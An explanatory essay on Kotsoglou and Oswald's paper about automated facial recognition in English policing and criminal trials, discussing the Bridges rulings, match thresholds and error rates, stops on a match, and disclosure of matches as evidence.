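# Kotsoglou and Oswald on automated facial recognition as evidence and as a trigger for police intervention

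## The paper, how face matching works, and the Bridges case

*The long arm of the algorithm?* is a four-page paper by the legal scholars Kyriakos Kotsoglou and Marion Oswald, published online on 13 January 2020 in the journal *Forensic Science International: Synergy*. It is about automated facial recognition (AFR) and what police and criminal courts in England and Wales may do with the results. AFR software compares measurements taken from two face images to assess whether they show the same person. Both authors worked at the law school of Northumbria University in Newcastle. Kotsoglou had written on the standard of proof and expert testimony, and Oswald on how administrative law governs public bodies that use algorithms to help make decisions.

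Kotsoglou and Oswald wrote the paper in response to a High Court ruling from four months earlier, *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019), in which two judges dismissed a challenge to South Wales Police's scanning of crowds. Counsel told the judges that no court in the world had considered the technology before. Kotsoglou and Oswald argue that the judgment gives no "green light" to other uses of AFR, because whether a use is lawful depends on its facts. They pick out two uses that the judges did not examine: a match as an officer's reason for stopping someone, and a match as evidence in a criminal trial. They say they are not writing a traditional case-note, and they are interested mostly in what the ruling left undecided.

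### From a face to a match

Kotsoglou and Oswald trace the idea of identifying people by measuring them to Bertillon, a founder of forensic science who recorded suspects' bodily measurements. The High Court divided modern face matching into six stages. In the first, before anyone walks past a camera, the police compile a watchlist of face images of people they are looking for, and the software expresses the features of each face as numbers, known as a template. South Wales Police drew its watchlists mainly from custody photographs. The lists usually held 400 to 800 people, with a limit of 2,000 images. Some of those people had escaped from custody or were wanted on warrants. Others were suspected of offences, which did not have to be serious, or were missing or vulnerable, and a few were only of possible interest for intelligence.

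A camera on a van or a pole then films passers-by. The software detects and isolates each face in the frame, extracts its features into a new template, and compares that template with those on the watchlist. South Wales Police's system could scan 50 faces a second.

Each comparison produces a similarity score, which is higher the more alike the two faces are. Someone must choose a threshold, the score above which the software reports a match. No threshold will sort every pair correctly, because two pictures of the same man, taken years apart and in different light, may score lower than pictures of two similar-looking strangers. A low threshold picks out more of the people on the watchlist, including those filmed at a bad angle, but also flags more strangers. Raising it reduces the number of strangers flagged but misses more people on the watchlist. The High Court called the rates of these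 two errors the false alarm rate and the false reject rate.

Manufacturers usually suggest a threshold, commonly one that gives a false alarm rate of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 per cent, but most systems let the police force change it to any value. If the rate counts false matches per face scanned, and 20,000 people who are not on the watchlist pass the camera, a rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about twenty false matches, 0.01 per cent about two, and 0.001 per cent usually none.

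In their accepted manuscript, Kotsoglou and Oswald reverse this relation, as a comparison with the judgment shows. They write that a threshold set too high risks false positives and one set too low risks false negatives. The slip does not affect their later argument, which relies only on the trade-off between the two errors. There they correctly state that avoiding false negatives means more false positives.

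### The High Court's ruling of September 2019

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, brought the case with support from the campaign group Liberty. He sought judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. He said the cameras had scanned him twice, in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist, and no officer spoke to him. The force could not check whether it had scanned him, because the system immediately deletes unmatched faces, but it accepted for the purposes of the case that it had.

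The challenge concerned only AFR Locate, South Wales Police's live system. The force also ran AFR Identify, which compared pictures of unknown suspects from past crimes with about 500,000 custody photographs, but the High Court noted that this use was not in issue. Purshouse and Campbell (2022), in *Automated facial recognition and policing*, distinguish three police uses of AFR: checking the identity of someone under arrest, searching a database for a face from a crime scene, and scanning people live in public. Bridges dealt only with live scanning, so the ruling did not cover much of what police do with face matching.

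His main ground was Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A public authority may interfere with that right only if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and necessary for an aim such as preventing crime. Bridges first had to show that the scanning interfered with his right, and the judges agreed that it did, even though the data it produced lasted only a moment. The police had likened the scanning to photographing people in a public place, which English courts do not ordinarily treat as an interference. The judges said AFR Locate "goes much further than the simple taking of a photograph", because the software extracts biometric data that, like a fingerprint, can single out one person.

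Bridges then lost on whether the interference was lawful. No statute authorises the police to use AFR, and they rely on their powers to prevent and detect crime under the common law, which judges have built up case by case. Those powers do not extend to "intrusive methods" of gathering information. The High Court took this phrase to mean physical intrusion, such as entering a home or using force on someone, and so found AFR "no more intrusive than the use of CCTV in the streets". The common law powers were therefore "amply sufficient". The judges also found enough rules governing how the police used these powers in the Data Protection Act 2018, the government's Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, and the force's own published policies. They thought it neither necessary nor practical for legislation to define the precise circumstances in which the police could use the system.

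The High Court then considered proportionality. English courts ask whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right, whether the measure is rationally connected to it, whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough, and whether the measure strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community. Only the last two were in dispute, and the court found for the police on both. The force had used the cameras openly, for a limited time and over a limited area, to look for particular people, and nobody had been wrongly arrested. Officers could not have learned from CCTV alone whether anyone present was on the watchlist. Bridges argued that the police should look only for people wanted for serious crime, and the judges replied that the make-up of the watchlist had no effect on him.

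The High Court agreed with Bridges that the software processed personal data about passers-by, but held that data protection law allowed it. The force had argued that it processed personal data only about people on the watchlist, whom it could name. The court held that a template distinguishes a passer-by from everyone else even if the police cannot name them, and that the scanning was "sensitive processing", which the 2018 Act permits only where it is strictly necessary. It held that the findings on proportionality met that test. It accepted the force's assessment of the risks to people's data and left open whether a separate policy document was detailed enough. It also rejected a claim under the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, because the force had no particular reason in April 2017 to suspect that its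 software was biased.

The judges wrote that they could sensibly say only so much about future use, since "questions of proportionality are generally fact sensitive", and that anyone affected later could call on the police to justify their actions on the facts of that person's case. Kotsoglou and Oswald base their thesis on this passage.

### Two criticisms of the ruling

Kotsoglou and Oswald first criticise the judges' comparison of AFR with CCTV. The judges held that AFR goes much further than taking a photograph, yet found it no more intrusive than a street camera. The authors call this contradictory and suspect that the comparison influenced the finding on proportionality, including the refusal to limit police use of AFR to serious crime.

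The High Court's two remarks contradict each other more in wording than in reasoning, because they answer different questions. One was whether scanning affects private life at all, and the other was whether it involves the kind of physical intrusion that the common law does not cover. A method can affect private life without intruding physically. The judges also did not expressly rely on the supposed likeness to CCTV in the passage on proportionality, where they said they would apply close scrutiny because the data was sensitive. Still, the statement that the method "simply involves taking a photograph of someone's face" and running algorithms on it is hard to reconcile with the court's earlier insistence that it does much more.

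The second criticism matters more for the rest of the paper. Kotsoglou and Oswald argue that the judges looked at the broad purposes of scanning, such as public safety and crime detection, and paid too little attention to what police specifically do with a match and how that affects the person matched. They cite Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, who pointed out in a 2019 report on the Metropolitan Police's London trials that a measure may be necessary for some purposes and not for others. For example, a court could easily accept scanning to find an escaped prisoner but not to record who attended a protest, even though both are policing.

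The judges noted that the force sorted its responses by colour: red for an immediate response, amber for an arrest, and green for identifying someone for intelligence purposes only. They did not weigh the three separately or ask what legal power an officer would use in each. The police had not stopped Bridges, so his case did not raise the point. The criticism is therefore weaker as a claim that the judges erred, but stronger as a reason not to extend the ruling to people whom the police do stop.

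### The Court of Appeal's reversal

On 11 August 2020, seven months after the paper came out, three Court of Appeal judges unanimously reversed the earlier result in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Bridges succeeded on three of his five grounds of appeal: the legal framework, the data protection impact assessment and the equality duty. He failed on proportionality and on the policy document. South Wales Police confirmed that it would not seek to appeal, according to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020).

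By then both sides accepted that the police had the power to use AFR Locate, but they still disputed whether the rules around that power were tight enough. The Court of Appeal found two gaps, which it called the "who question" and the "where question". One of the force's documents allowed it to put "persons where intelligence is required" on a watchlist, which could cover anyone the police were interested in. Another document recorded that the force had used the cameras at every type of event from concerts to indoor arenas. The judges pointed out that this described past practice without limiting where the cameras could go. For instance, officers did not need reasonable grounds to think that someone on the watchlist would be there. Because the police had so much discretion, the interference was not "in accordance with the law".

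The remedy may be modest, because the Court of Appeal did not require an Act of Parliament and accepted that a force's own published policies can count as law for this purpose. Purshouse and Campbell infer that a force might only need to narrow its wording on who can be put on a watchlist and where the technology can be used. They criticise the judgment for leaving the police so much room to continue using it.

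This part of the ruling largely answers the paper's first criticism. The Court of Appeal refused to treat AFR as analogous to photographs or CCTV because the technology is new, it captures large numbers of people who are of no interest to the police, the law classes the data as sensitive, and the processing is automated. But the court gave these reasons when deciding how precise the rules had to be. Kotsoglou and Oswald's criticism was mainly about proportionality, and the High Court's conclusion on that issue stood.

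The judges did not need to consider proportionality once they had found the interference unlawful, but they had heard full argument and dealt with it anyway. Counsel for Bridges said that the High Court should have counted the effect on everyone whom the cameras scanned. The Court of Appeal replied that Bridges had complained only of what happened to him, and that the effect on others in his position was just as negligible. In its view, a slight impact does not become more serious because many people share it: "It is not a question of simple multiplication." Even if that reasoning is right about mass surveillance, it covers only people in a position like his, whose faces the software scanned and deleted. It has little bearing on a passer-by whom the software wrongly matches and an officer then stops.

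So the second criticism went mostly unanswered. The "who" and "where" questions concern what the police decide before they switch on the cameras, while Kotsoglou and Oswald were asking what happens after a match. In its account of the facts, the Court of Appeal mentioned that officers might speak to a matched person, or search or arrest them under statutory powers "if appropriate", but it did not examine when that would be appropriate. It also declined to consider hypothetical scenarios and left other uses of police power to be decided if such a case arose. On this point the appeal supports the paper's thesis, since a second court had now confined itself to the facts before it.

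The Court of Appeal decided the two data protection grounds on narrower points. It found the impact assessment deficient because the assessment assumed that the scanning complied with Article 8, and the court had just held that it did not. It rejected the challenge to the policy document because both deployments took place before the 2018 Act came into force.

The appeal went furthest beyond the paper on the equality duty. The High Court had found "an air of unreality" about this claim, but the Court of Appeal thought it raised a serious issue of public concern. The duty is procedural and requires a public body to take reasonable steps to find out whether a policy might affect some groups worse than others, even if it turns out not to. South Wales Police had never checked its software for bias by race or sex. An officer's review of past matches had found none, but it left out everyone who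 passed the cameras without a match, so there was nothing to compare the matches with. The manufacturer, for commercial reasons, would not release details of the faces on which it had trained the software. The judges found that understandable, but held that neither the manufacturer's refusal nor an officer's review of each match relieved the force of its own duty. They made no finding that the software was biased.

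Kotsoglou and Oswald had set this ground aside in a parenthesis, "which we do not discuss". That is a fair choice in such a short paper, though the subject is closely related to their own concern with the threshold, because one threshold can produce more false matches in some groups than in others. Purshouse and Campbell cite tests of 189 commercial algorithms that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2019. Many algorithms performed differently across demographic groups, and the rate of false matches was high for African American women in searches of one face against a database.

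## Can a match justify stopping someone?

Many police powers in England and Wales depend on reasonable suspicion. The most relevant here are in the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE). Section 1 lets an officer stop and search someone in public on reasonable grounds to suspect that they are carrying stolen goods, a weapon or certain other prohibited articles. Section 24 lets an officer arrest someone without a warrant on reasonable grounds to suspect that they have committed an offence, are committing one or are about to.

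PACE does not define "reasonable". Kotsoglou and Oswald explain that English law leaves ordinary words like this undefined so that decision-makers can draw on their own experience. But Code A, the code of practice on stop and search, requires a suspicion to have an objective basis in facts, information or intelligence. Personal factors cannot support a suspicion unless the police have information or intelligence that describes the person they want. A watchlist photograph is arguably a very detailed description of that kind, so the Code does not obviously rule out relying on a match.

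### Who someone is and why the police want them

A match is evidence that a passer-by is a particular person on the watchlist. What an officer may then do depends on why the police listed that person, but Kotsoglou and Oswald say little about this step.

If a court has issued an arrest warrant, an officer who correctly recognises the person can arrest them on it. If the police suspect the person of an offence, section 24 may apply, provided that the officer knows enough about the grounds. A search under section 1 requires more, because the fact that the police suspect a man of a burglary last month is not evidence of what he is carrying today. If the person is on record only as missing, they may have done nothing wrong, so none of these powers may apply.

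Police forces also list people who must obey a court order. London's Metropolitan Police describes one such case in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), a summary of its annual report on live facial recognition (LFR), the usual police term for AFR run in real time. In July 2025 cameras in Lewisham picked out a registered sex offender whom a court had banned from using software that hides browsing history. Officers found that he was using a private browsing application, and he went to prison. The match identified him, but the evidence of an offence came from what officers found afterwards. At the Notting Hill Carnival a month later, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions.

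According to the High Court, facial recognition software correctly matched a woman at the Cardiff arms fair in March 2018, one of the two deployments in Bridges. She had already received a suspended sentence for making a false bomb report at the previous year's event. Officers told the event's commander that she was there and took no further action.

The same gap between a correct match and a reason to act appears in larger numbers. The Metropolitan Police (the Met) recorded 221 matches over the two days of the 2026 Carnival in its deployment log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). Officers confirmed only one match as false. They made 129 arrests and took no action on about a third of the matches. The log doesn't include the reasons, and officers may simply have lost some people in the crowd. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objects in *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition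 branded “chilling” by campaigners* that most people flagged in the period covered by the annual report were not wanted for arrest. When the Met did make arrests, it usually had a reason before the person reached the camera. Of the 962 arrests it made in that period, Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* lists 549 as people wanted by the courts and 347 as people wanted by the force itself.

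On an ordinary street, English law gives an officer who is unsure about a match few options between a voluntary conversation and an arrest. The police have no general power to hold someone while they find out who that person is. Officers may ask, but people may ordinarily decline to answer and walk away. Section 24 allows an arrest to establish a name, but only if the officer already suspects the person of an offence. Some special powers go further. Schedule 7 to the Terrorism Act 2000, for instance, lets officers examine travellers at ports and airports without reasonable suspicion, and the Met may put people on a watchlist for that purpose.

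### Is a match an "objective" ground?

Kotsoglou and Oswald expected that police would soon stop and arrest people partly because of a match. They believe that doing so because of a match alone would be unlawful. They argue that a match is neither objective nor sufficient for an officer to act on, although it may appear to be.

Kotsoglou and Oswald start from the fact that the software's output is probabilistic. A high similarity score does not establish that two images show the same person. Whoever sets the threshold chooses whether to favour missed people or false matches, and the officer on the street usually has no part in this choice. Kotsoglou and Oswald ask whether that officer would be justified in regarding the output as objective. They don't answer the question, but they clearly doubt that the officer would be.

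Kotsoglou and Oswald are right that the threshold is a matter of choice. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a High Court judgment on the Met's use of LFR, Holgate and Farbey (2026) record that the force kept its threshold at 0.6 from January 2020 until June 2024, used 0.62 for part of July, and has used 0.64 since 25 July 2024. No law required these settings. Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* quotes guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for the police, that the threshold should keep the false alert rate "to an acceptable level", but how many people it is acceptable to flag wrongly is not a technical question.

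A match may still pass the test in Code A. The Code requires an objective basis in facts, information or intelligence, rather than a hunch or a prejudice. It does not require that nobody's priorities influenced how the police obtained them. A shopkeeper's description of a thief is uncertain too, and a shopkeeper determined to catch every thief will report more innocent customers, but an officer may still act on the description. A match also does not fail the test just because it is only probable, since suspicion is by its nature about things that are not yet certain.

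This objection defeats the argument as Kotsoglou and Oswald word it. A score above the threshold is a fact about two images, no matter who chose the threshold. But facts differ in how much suspicion they can support. How much a match supports depends on how often matches at that threshold, on that street and with that watchlist, are correct. An officer who is told only that there has been a match does not know how often that is.

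### How often a match is right

Suppose 50,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. The share of matches that are true is the number of listed people found divided by the total number of matches, true and false. The table's rows run from a low threshold to a high one.

| False match rate per face | Listed people found | False matches | Share of matches that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
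| 0.1% | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 0.01% | 7 | 5 | 58% |
| 0.001% | 6 | 0.5 on average | 92% |

These figures are invented, except for the manufacturers' three usual rates. About six out of seven matches would be wrong at a false match rate of 0.1 per cent, even though that rate sounds very low, so an officer who knew this would have a poor reason to detain anybody. The officer would have a good reason if the rate were 0.001 per cent.

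The share of matches that are true also depends on how many listed people walk past. If there were only one instead of ten, and the software had a 60 per cent chance of finding that person, only about 55 per cent of matches would be true, even with the same camera and the strictest threshold in the table.

On 21 December 2017, South Wales Police used watchlists of 919 people in the Cardiff shopping street where Bridges said the cameras had scanned him. One person on the lists was a suspect in a serious crime, 382 were wanted on warrants and 536 were suspects in other crimes. According to the High Court, the software reported ten matches in eight hours, eight of them correct, and the police made two arrests. Ten matches are too few to give a reliable rate, but if four out of five matches are right, a match would ordinarily be enough to suspect that someone is the person on the list.

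The Met's recent figures are much better. In its summary of the year to September 2025, the force counted ten false matches from more than three million faces. If each of its 962 arrests followed a separate true match, no more than about 1 per cent of matches were false. The force's log for January to August 2026 lists about 2,370 matches, of which officers confirmed 13 as false, or roughly one in 180. The log classes a few dozen others as true although officers never confirmed them. Even if all of those were false, false matches would make up only about 2 per cent of the total.

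These are the force's own counts, made with its present settings and watchlists. A longer watchlist makes false matches more likely because each face on it is another chance of a mistake. Holgate and Farbey report that when the National Physical Laboratory tested the Met's software in 2023 at a threshold of 0.6, the software made one false match for about every 60,000 faces with a watchlist of 1,000 people, and one for every 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. In 2026 the Met's lists held between about 15,000 and 19,000 people. The higher threshold has presumably helped to keep false matches down. Between January and 10 September 2024, a period that includes the change, 2.1 per cent of the Met's matches were false. None of the 453 matches in the rest of that year was false. The log cannot show how many listed people the software missed because of the higher threshold.

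A system can also have a low error rate per face and very little success. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that police on London's railways scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. That false match rate per face is lower than the Met's, but an officer who received a match there would still need to know how many of the other matches had been correct.

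The few people whom the software wrongly matches may not be representative of the public. Eight of the Met's ten false matches in the year to September 2025 were of black people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Ten cases are too few to show that the software is biased, and the result also depends on who walked past the cameras. In the 2026 case, the Met gave evidence that the National Physical Laboratory had found no statistically significant difference in errors by race or sex, and nobody contested this.

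The point about probability is much weaker when more than 97 matches in 100 are right. A Met officer who receives a match then has good reason to suspect that the passer-by is the listed person. The officer still has to know why the police listed that person, and the system's overall accuracy is not enough to justify stopping someone who does not look like the photograph up close.

### Do officers catch the mistakes?

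In Bridges the police relied on officers to do this. When the software reported a match, an operator compared the two images and did nothing more if he thought they showed different people. If he thought they showed the same person, he could tell officers nearby, who were supposed to make their own assessment before stepping in. The High Court called this use of the "human eye" an important safeguard.

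Kotsoglou and Oswald say that a bare score from a computer can strongly influence the person who receives it, citing a chapter by Cooke and Michie on assessing the risk of violence. Officers who simply act on the match may unlawfully fetter their discretion. Under administrative law, an official to whom the law gives a choice must make that choice rather than automatically follow a fixed rule or somebody else's decision.

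The comparison with risk scores is imperfect, because an officer can check a match by comparing the photograph with the person's face, whereas nobody can check a prediction of violence by looking at the prisoner. An officer who looks properly and agrees with the software has used their discretion, even if the match influenced them. But this check is less reliable than it seems, because the software's false matches are usually between people who look alike, and those are the cases an officer is also most likely to get wrong. The Court of Appeal made a related point in Bridges, remarking that human beings also make mistakes, particularly in identifying people.

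Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray watched officers do this work for their 2019 report on the Met's trials. Over six deployments, the software produced 42 matches that the researchers could assess. Officers compared the images, rejected 16 matches and judged 26 credible. They lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. The software had identified eight of those stopped correctly and 14 wrongly. The officers had therefore approved many mistaken matches, and nobody knows whether all 16 they rejected were wrong.

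The software has improved a great deal since then, but it is less clear that officers have become better at checking its matches. The Met recorded ten false matches in the year to September 2025, and officers spoke to six of the people concerned. In Cardiff in December 2017, officers took no action on one of the two false matches. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that someone the software wrongly matches has a substantial chance of being approached by a police officer. The Met can fairly reply that each of its six conversations lasted less than five minutes and that it arrested nobody because of a false match. On that view, the conversation is how officers check the match, and it worked. But Kotsoglou and Oswald were writing about interventions short of arrest, and for the person stopped, a conversation with the police is one of these.

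Under the Met's policy of September 2024, officers must not automatically approach someone because of a match, although the "general expectation" is that they will do so once they have reviewed the images. They should not treat a match alone as sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention, and should make further enquiries first. For stops, this is close to what Kotsoglou and Oswald wanted, but the Met can change its own policy.

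An exception also weakens it. If someone does not comply, and the officer honestly believes it is necessary to arrest or detain them before making further checks, the officer may do so and make the checks as soon as practicable. PACE requires reasonable grounds, not just an honest belief, and a force cannot lower that standard by policy. Yet the exception applies just when an officer may have little to go on except the match. Someone who exercises the right to say nothing and walk on could easily look non-compliant.

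### The stop of Shaun Thompson

On 23 February 2024 Shaun Thompson walked past the Met's cameras near London Bridge. Thompson, who is black, volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that tries to keep young people in London away from violence. The software matched him with his brother, for whom a court had issued a warrant for breach of bail, and the police stopped Thompson by mistake. The brother was on bail over an allegation that he had caused Thompson grievous bodily harm.

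Holgate and Farbey write that the officers doubted whether Thompson was the man on the watchlist but still questioned him and made him prove who he was. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after checking the information about his brother on the Police National Computer. He also showed them a copy of his passport photograph on his phone.

The warrant would have justified arresting the brother, so the question was whether this man was him. The strong likeness was some evidence that he was, though the officers' own doubts counted against it. His refusal to give fingerprints did very little to show that he was somebody else. If the officers' doubts left them without reasonable grounds to believe he was the brother, the warrant gave them no basis for arresting him. The case also partly supports the worry about deference, because the match shaped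 how the officers treated the man even though they doubted he was the one they wanted.

No court has decided whether the stop was lawful. Thompson began a claim in May 2024 with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, who had seen the stop. He argued from the start that the Met's policy put too few limits on whom the force could list and where it could use the cameras. The Met replaced the policy that September. In December 2024 the parties agreed that the claimants would withdraw this part of the case and Thompson would receive a settlement.

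The judgment of 21 April 2026 therefore concerned only the new policy. Thompson and Carlo argued that it still left officers so much discretion that its use was not "in accordance with the law", the ground on which Bridges had won in the Court of Appeal. Under the policy the Met may use LFR at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in certain security operations, or where it has specific intelligence that a listed person is likely to be present. A crime hotspot is a small area that ranks in the top quarter of its police district for its crime rate or for how fast that rate is rising. The claimants' expert, Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, estimated that hotspots and the routes into them covered 85 per cent of the area that the Met polices. The Met replied that he had counted places such as rivers and private gardens, and that the hotspots where it could put cameras covered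 only 7.6 per cent of London.

Holgate and Farbey ruled for the Met. As a post on the media law blog Inforrm points out, the claimants did not argue that the use of LFR was unnecessary or disproportionate, so the judges did not consider it. They also did not have to say what an officer needs to suspect before acting on a match. They quoted the Met's rule that a match alone should not be enough, but only to describe the policy, and they did not decide whether PACE requires it. By May 2026 Thompson had said he intended to appeal. An appeal would again be about the current policy, because he has settled his claim over the earlier policy.

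## A match as evidence in a criminal trial

Police also use facial recognition after a crime, to identify a person in a recording. *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), an appeal judgment in a robbery case, describes the usual steps. An investigator takes a still from the recording, known as the probe image, and may correct its lighting or even change the facial expression. The software compares it with a database, often of custody photographs, and returns the most similar faces, ranked by similarity score. Someone then chooses which faces to pass to the detectives.

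### Individualisation

Kotsoglou and Oswald object to what forensic scientists call individualisation, the claim that a trace or image comes from one particular person and no one else. An expert makes this claim by saying that the man in the recording is the defendant, but not by saying only that the two faces are very alike.

All forensic methods make mistakes, and some have little scientific support, but Kotsoglou and Oswald say that individualisation, or attributing a trace to one person and no one else, would be a problem even without these faults. They cite David Stoney, who asked in 1991 what had made anyone think that statistics could individualise, and Michael Saks and Jonathan Koehler, who called individualisation a fallacy in 2008. The argument is that a rare resemblance is not necessarily unique. If only one person in a million looks as much like the man in the recording as the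 defendant does, there are about 70 such people in the United Kingdom, and comparing the two images more closely cannot show which of them was there. A rarer resemblance means fewer such people, but it does not prove that there is only one, because nobody has compared the recording with everyone else. Kotsoglou and Oswald, following Stoney, call the step from rare to unique a "leap of faith".

Experts took this step wrongly after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, as Hefetz (2025) recounts in *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence*. The FBI searched its fingerprint database for a partial print from a bag linked to the attack, and the system returned 20 candidates. Three FBI experts and a court-appointed examiner for the defence all concluded that the print came from candidate 17, the American lawyer Brandon Mayfield. Spanish police later identified it as another man's. A larger database makes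 such a mistake more likely, as does a longer watchlist.

Kotsoglou and Oswald argue that a conclusion about identity is a decision, which needs more than the data from the images, and that nobody should present it as a scientific finding. They cannot be objecting to all such conclusions, since a jury often has to reach one before it can convict.

### Evidence and proof

Kotsoglou and Oswald therefore distinguish evidence from proof. Evidence is the admissible information that a court uses to settle disputed facts. In England and Wales, the prosecution proves guilt only if its evidence as a whole makes the jury sure. A match can contribute to that proof, but how sure a jury should be depends partly on how bad it is to convict an innocent person, which nobody can determine by measuring a face.

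The criminal law treats convicting the innocent as worse than acquitting the guilty. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and Kotsoglou and Oswald quote a similar remark from the US Supreme Court case *In re Winship* (1970). A manufacturer choosing the threshold for a match may weigh the two errors differently.

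The manufacturer's choice of threshold matters less at a trial than in the street, because jurors do not convict just because a score has passed it, and they can acquit whatever the setting. During an investigation, the police may reasonably accept more false matches in order to miss fewer true ones, because they can rule people out later. Fasciale (2026), in *State v. Tybear Miles*, a judgment of the New Jersey Supreme Court, cites the biometrics expert Michael King, who explained that police may set a low threshold to fill the list of candidates. The danger is that somebody later treats a result from such a search as a test of identity.

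### Lynch v State of Florida

Kotsoglou and Oswald illustrate individualisation with the case of Willie Allen Lynch, whose appeal the Florida District Court of Appeal rejected in *Lynch v. State* (2018). In late 2015 two undercover officers bought $50 worth of crack cocaine from a man who called himself Midnight. One secretly photographed him with a phone. They did not arrest him, because that would have revealed they were police.

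The officers sent a photograph, the address and the nickname to a crime analyst. She looked first for people the police had arrested at that address, and then for people known as Midnight, but found nobody who looked like the man. She then ran a facial recognition search. The program used stars to show how likely each match was, and Lynch was the top result, with one star. The analyst did not know how many stars were possible or how the program worked. She sent the officers Lynch's photograph and entire criminal record, describing him as a possible match, and they decided that he was Midnight.

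Lynch's only defence at trial was that the officers had the wrong man. He asked for the other photographs the program had returned and for photographs of the other people known as Midnight. The judge refused because he thought they were irrelevant. The jury convicted Lynch, who received eight years in prison.

Lynch appealed under *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 US Supreme Court ruling that prosecutors must disclose evidence favourable to the accused. *You Can See My Face, Why Can’t I?*, a 2021 law review note, describes his appeal as apparently the first *Brady* claim about facial recognition. Lynch had to show a reasonable probability that the photographs would have changed the verdict, and the judges held that he had not. He could not show that the other people looked like him. His lawyer had not wanted to call the analyst, because her evidence would only have supported the officers'. The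 jurors had also compared the officer's photograph with Lynch himself.

The first of these reasons is circular, since Lynch could not show whom the photographs resembled without seeing them. The last is much stronger, but the judges were deciding whether to overturn a verdict, which requires a defendant to show more than that the photographs might have helped him prepare for trial. The digital rights group EFF and others told the Florida Supreme Court that defendants have a right to know how the software works and whether it produced other matches, but the court declined to hear the case in 2019.

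The Lynch case is an imperfect example of individualisation. Kotsoglou and Oswald quote the analyst's statement that an analyst "makes a judgment as to whether or not this is the individual", but she called Lynch only a possible match and did not testify at the trial. Two officers who had met the seller face to face told the jury that Lynch was Midnight. The search still influenced their evidence, because it led them to look at a single photograph of one man, together with his criminal record.

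### What the defence should receive

Kotsoglou and Oswald argue that the prosecution must tell the defence how it made the identification, which other matches it disregarded, and what the system's error rates and uncertainties are. Otherwise, they say, the trial would breach the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They want the defence to be able to cross-examine an expert witness about the system, as it would an eyewitness. Just as a barrister can ask an eyewitness how good the light was and whether she hesitated between two people, the defence could ask the expert how good the probe image was and who else the system listed as a possible match.

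This only works if an expert can answer. Lynch's analyst could not have explained the program even if she had testified, so a defendant in his position would also need his own expert.

In support, Kotsoglou and Oswald cite *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), in which a Belgian jury had convicted a man of murder without giving reasons. The European Court of Human Rights held that Article 6 does not require jurors to give reasons, but it called the defendant's ability to understand the verdict "a vital safeguard against arbitrariness". It found a breach because Taxquet could not tell from the questions the jurors had answered why they had convicted him. Kotsoglou and Oswald argue that jurors may keep their reasons to themselves but must have some. Jurors who rely on a match without knowing how often such matches are wrong arguably lack a good reason for their verdict.

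*Taxquet* concerned how a defendant can understand a verdict, so it is not direct authority on what the prosecution must disclose before trial. *Rowe and Davis v. United Kingdom* (2000), which Kotsoglou and Oswald do not cite, supports their argument better. The European Court held there that the prosecution should disclose all material evidence for and against the accused, though it allowed strictly necessary exceptions, for example to protect witnesses.

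English law already requires much of what Kotsoglou and Oswald want. Under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, prosecutors must disclose material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining their case or assisting the defence, whether or not they plan to use it at trial. If a defendant says that the police have the wrong man, a list on which somebody else ranked higher would ordinarily meet this test, as would a blurred probe image. It is less clear whether prosecutors must disclose details that only the manufacturer holds, because the duty mainly covers material that the prosecution has or has inspected. The prosecutor also decides first what meets the test, and a defendant who does not know about a search is unlikely to challenge that decision.

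The duty is wider if the prosecution calls an expert. The Criminal Procedure Rules then require the prosecution to disclose anything it knows of that might undermine the reliability of the expert's opinion. The practice directions also encourage judges to consider whether the opinion properly accounts for the method's margin of uncertainty. But English courts do not require statistics. In *R v Atkins* (2009), the Court of Appeal allowed a face comparison expert to tell the jury how strongly the images supported the prosecution's case, although no database showed how common the features were.

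### When the match was only a lead

If prosecutors do not use a facial recognition match at trial, they can object that it is irrelevant. In November 2019 a gunman robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, hit an employee with his pistol and took $8,950. State police analysts searched for his face, found no match and offered to try again with a better image. Detectives instead sent the footage to the New York police, where a detective chose a still, ran a search and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two employees then separately picked Arteaga's photograph out of a set of six. One had not been there during the robbery but thought she had seen the robber on an earlier visit.

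The trial judge refused to order more disclosure because the prosecution planned to rely on the two employees, not the software, and in the judge's view the search had only supplied a photograph. The New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision in June 2023. Arteaga had asked for thirteen items and already had two, the photograph the software matched and the list of candidates with their scores. The judges ordered the prosecution to provide the rest, including the error rates, any edited versions of the probe image, the analyst's notes and the software's source code. They still allowed the employees' identifications as evidence, but pointed out that if the search had found the wrong man, the employees had chosen from photographs that did not include the robber. The other names on the list might also point to a different suspect.

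Such identifications are also not fully independent of the match. A witness, like an officer checking a live match, may be misled by the same likeness that led the software to produce a false match. Her choice then supports the match less than it seems to.

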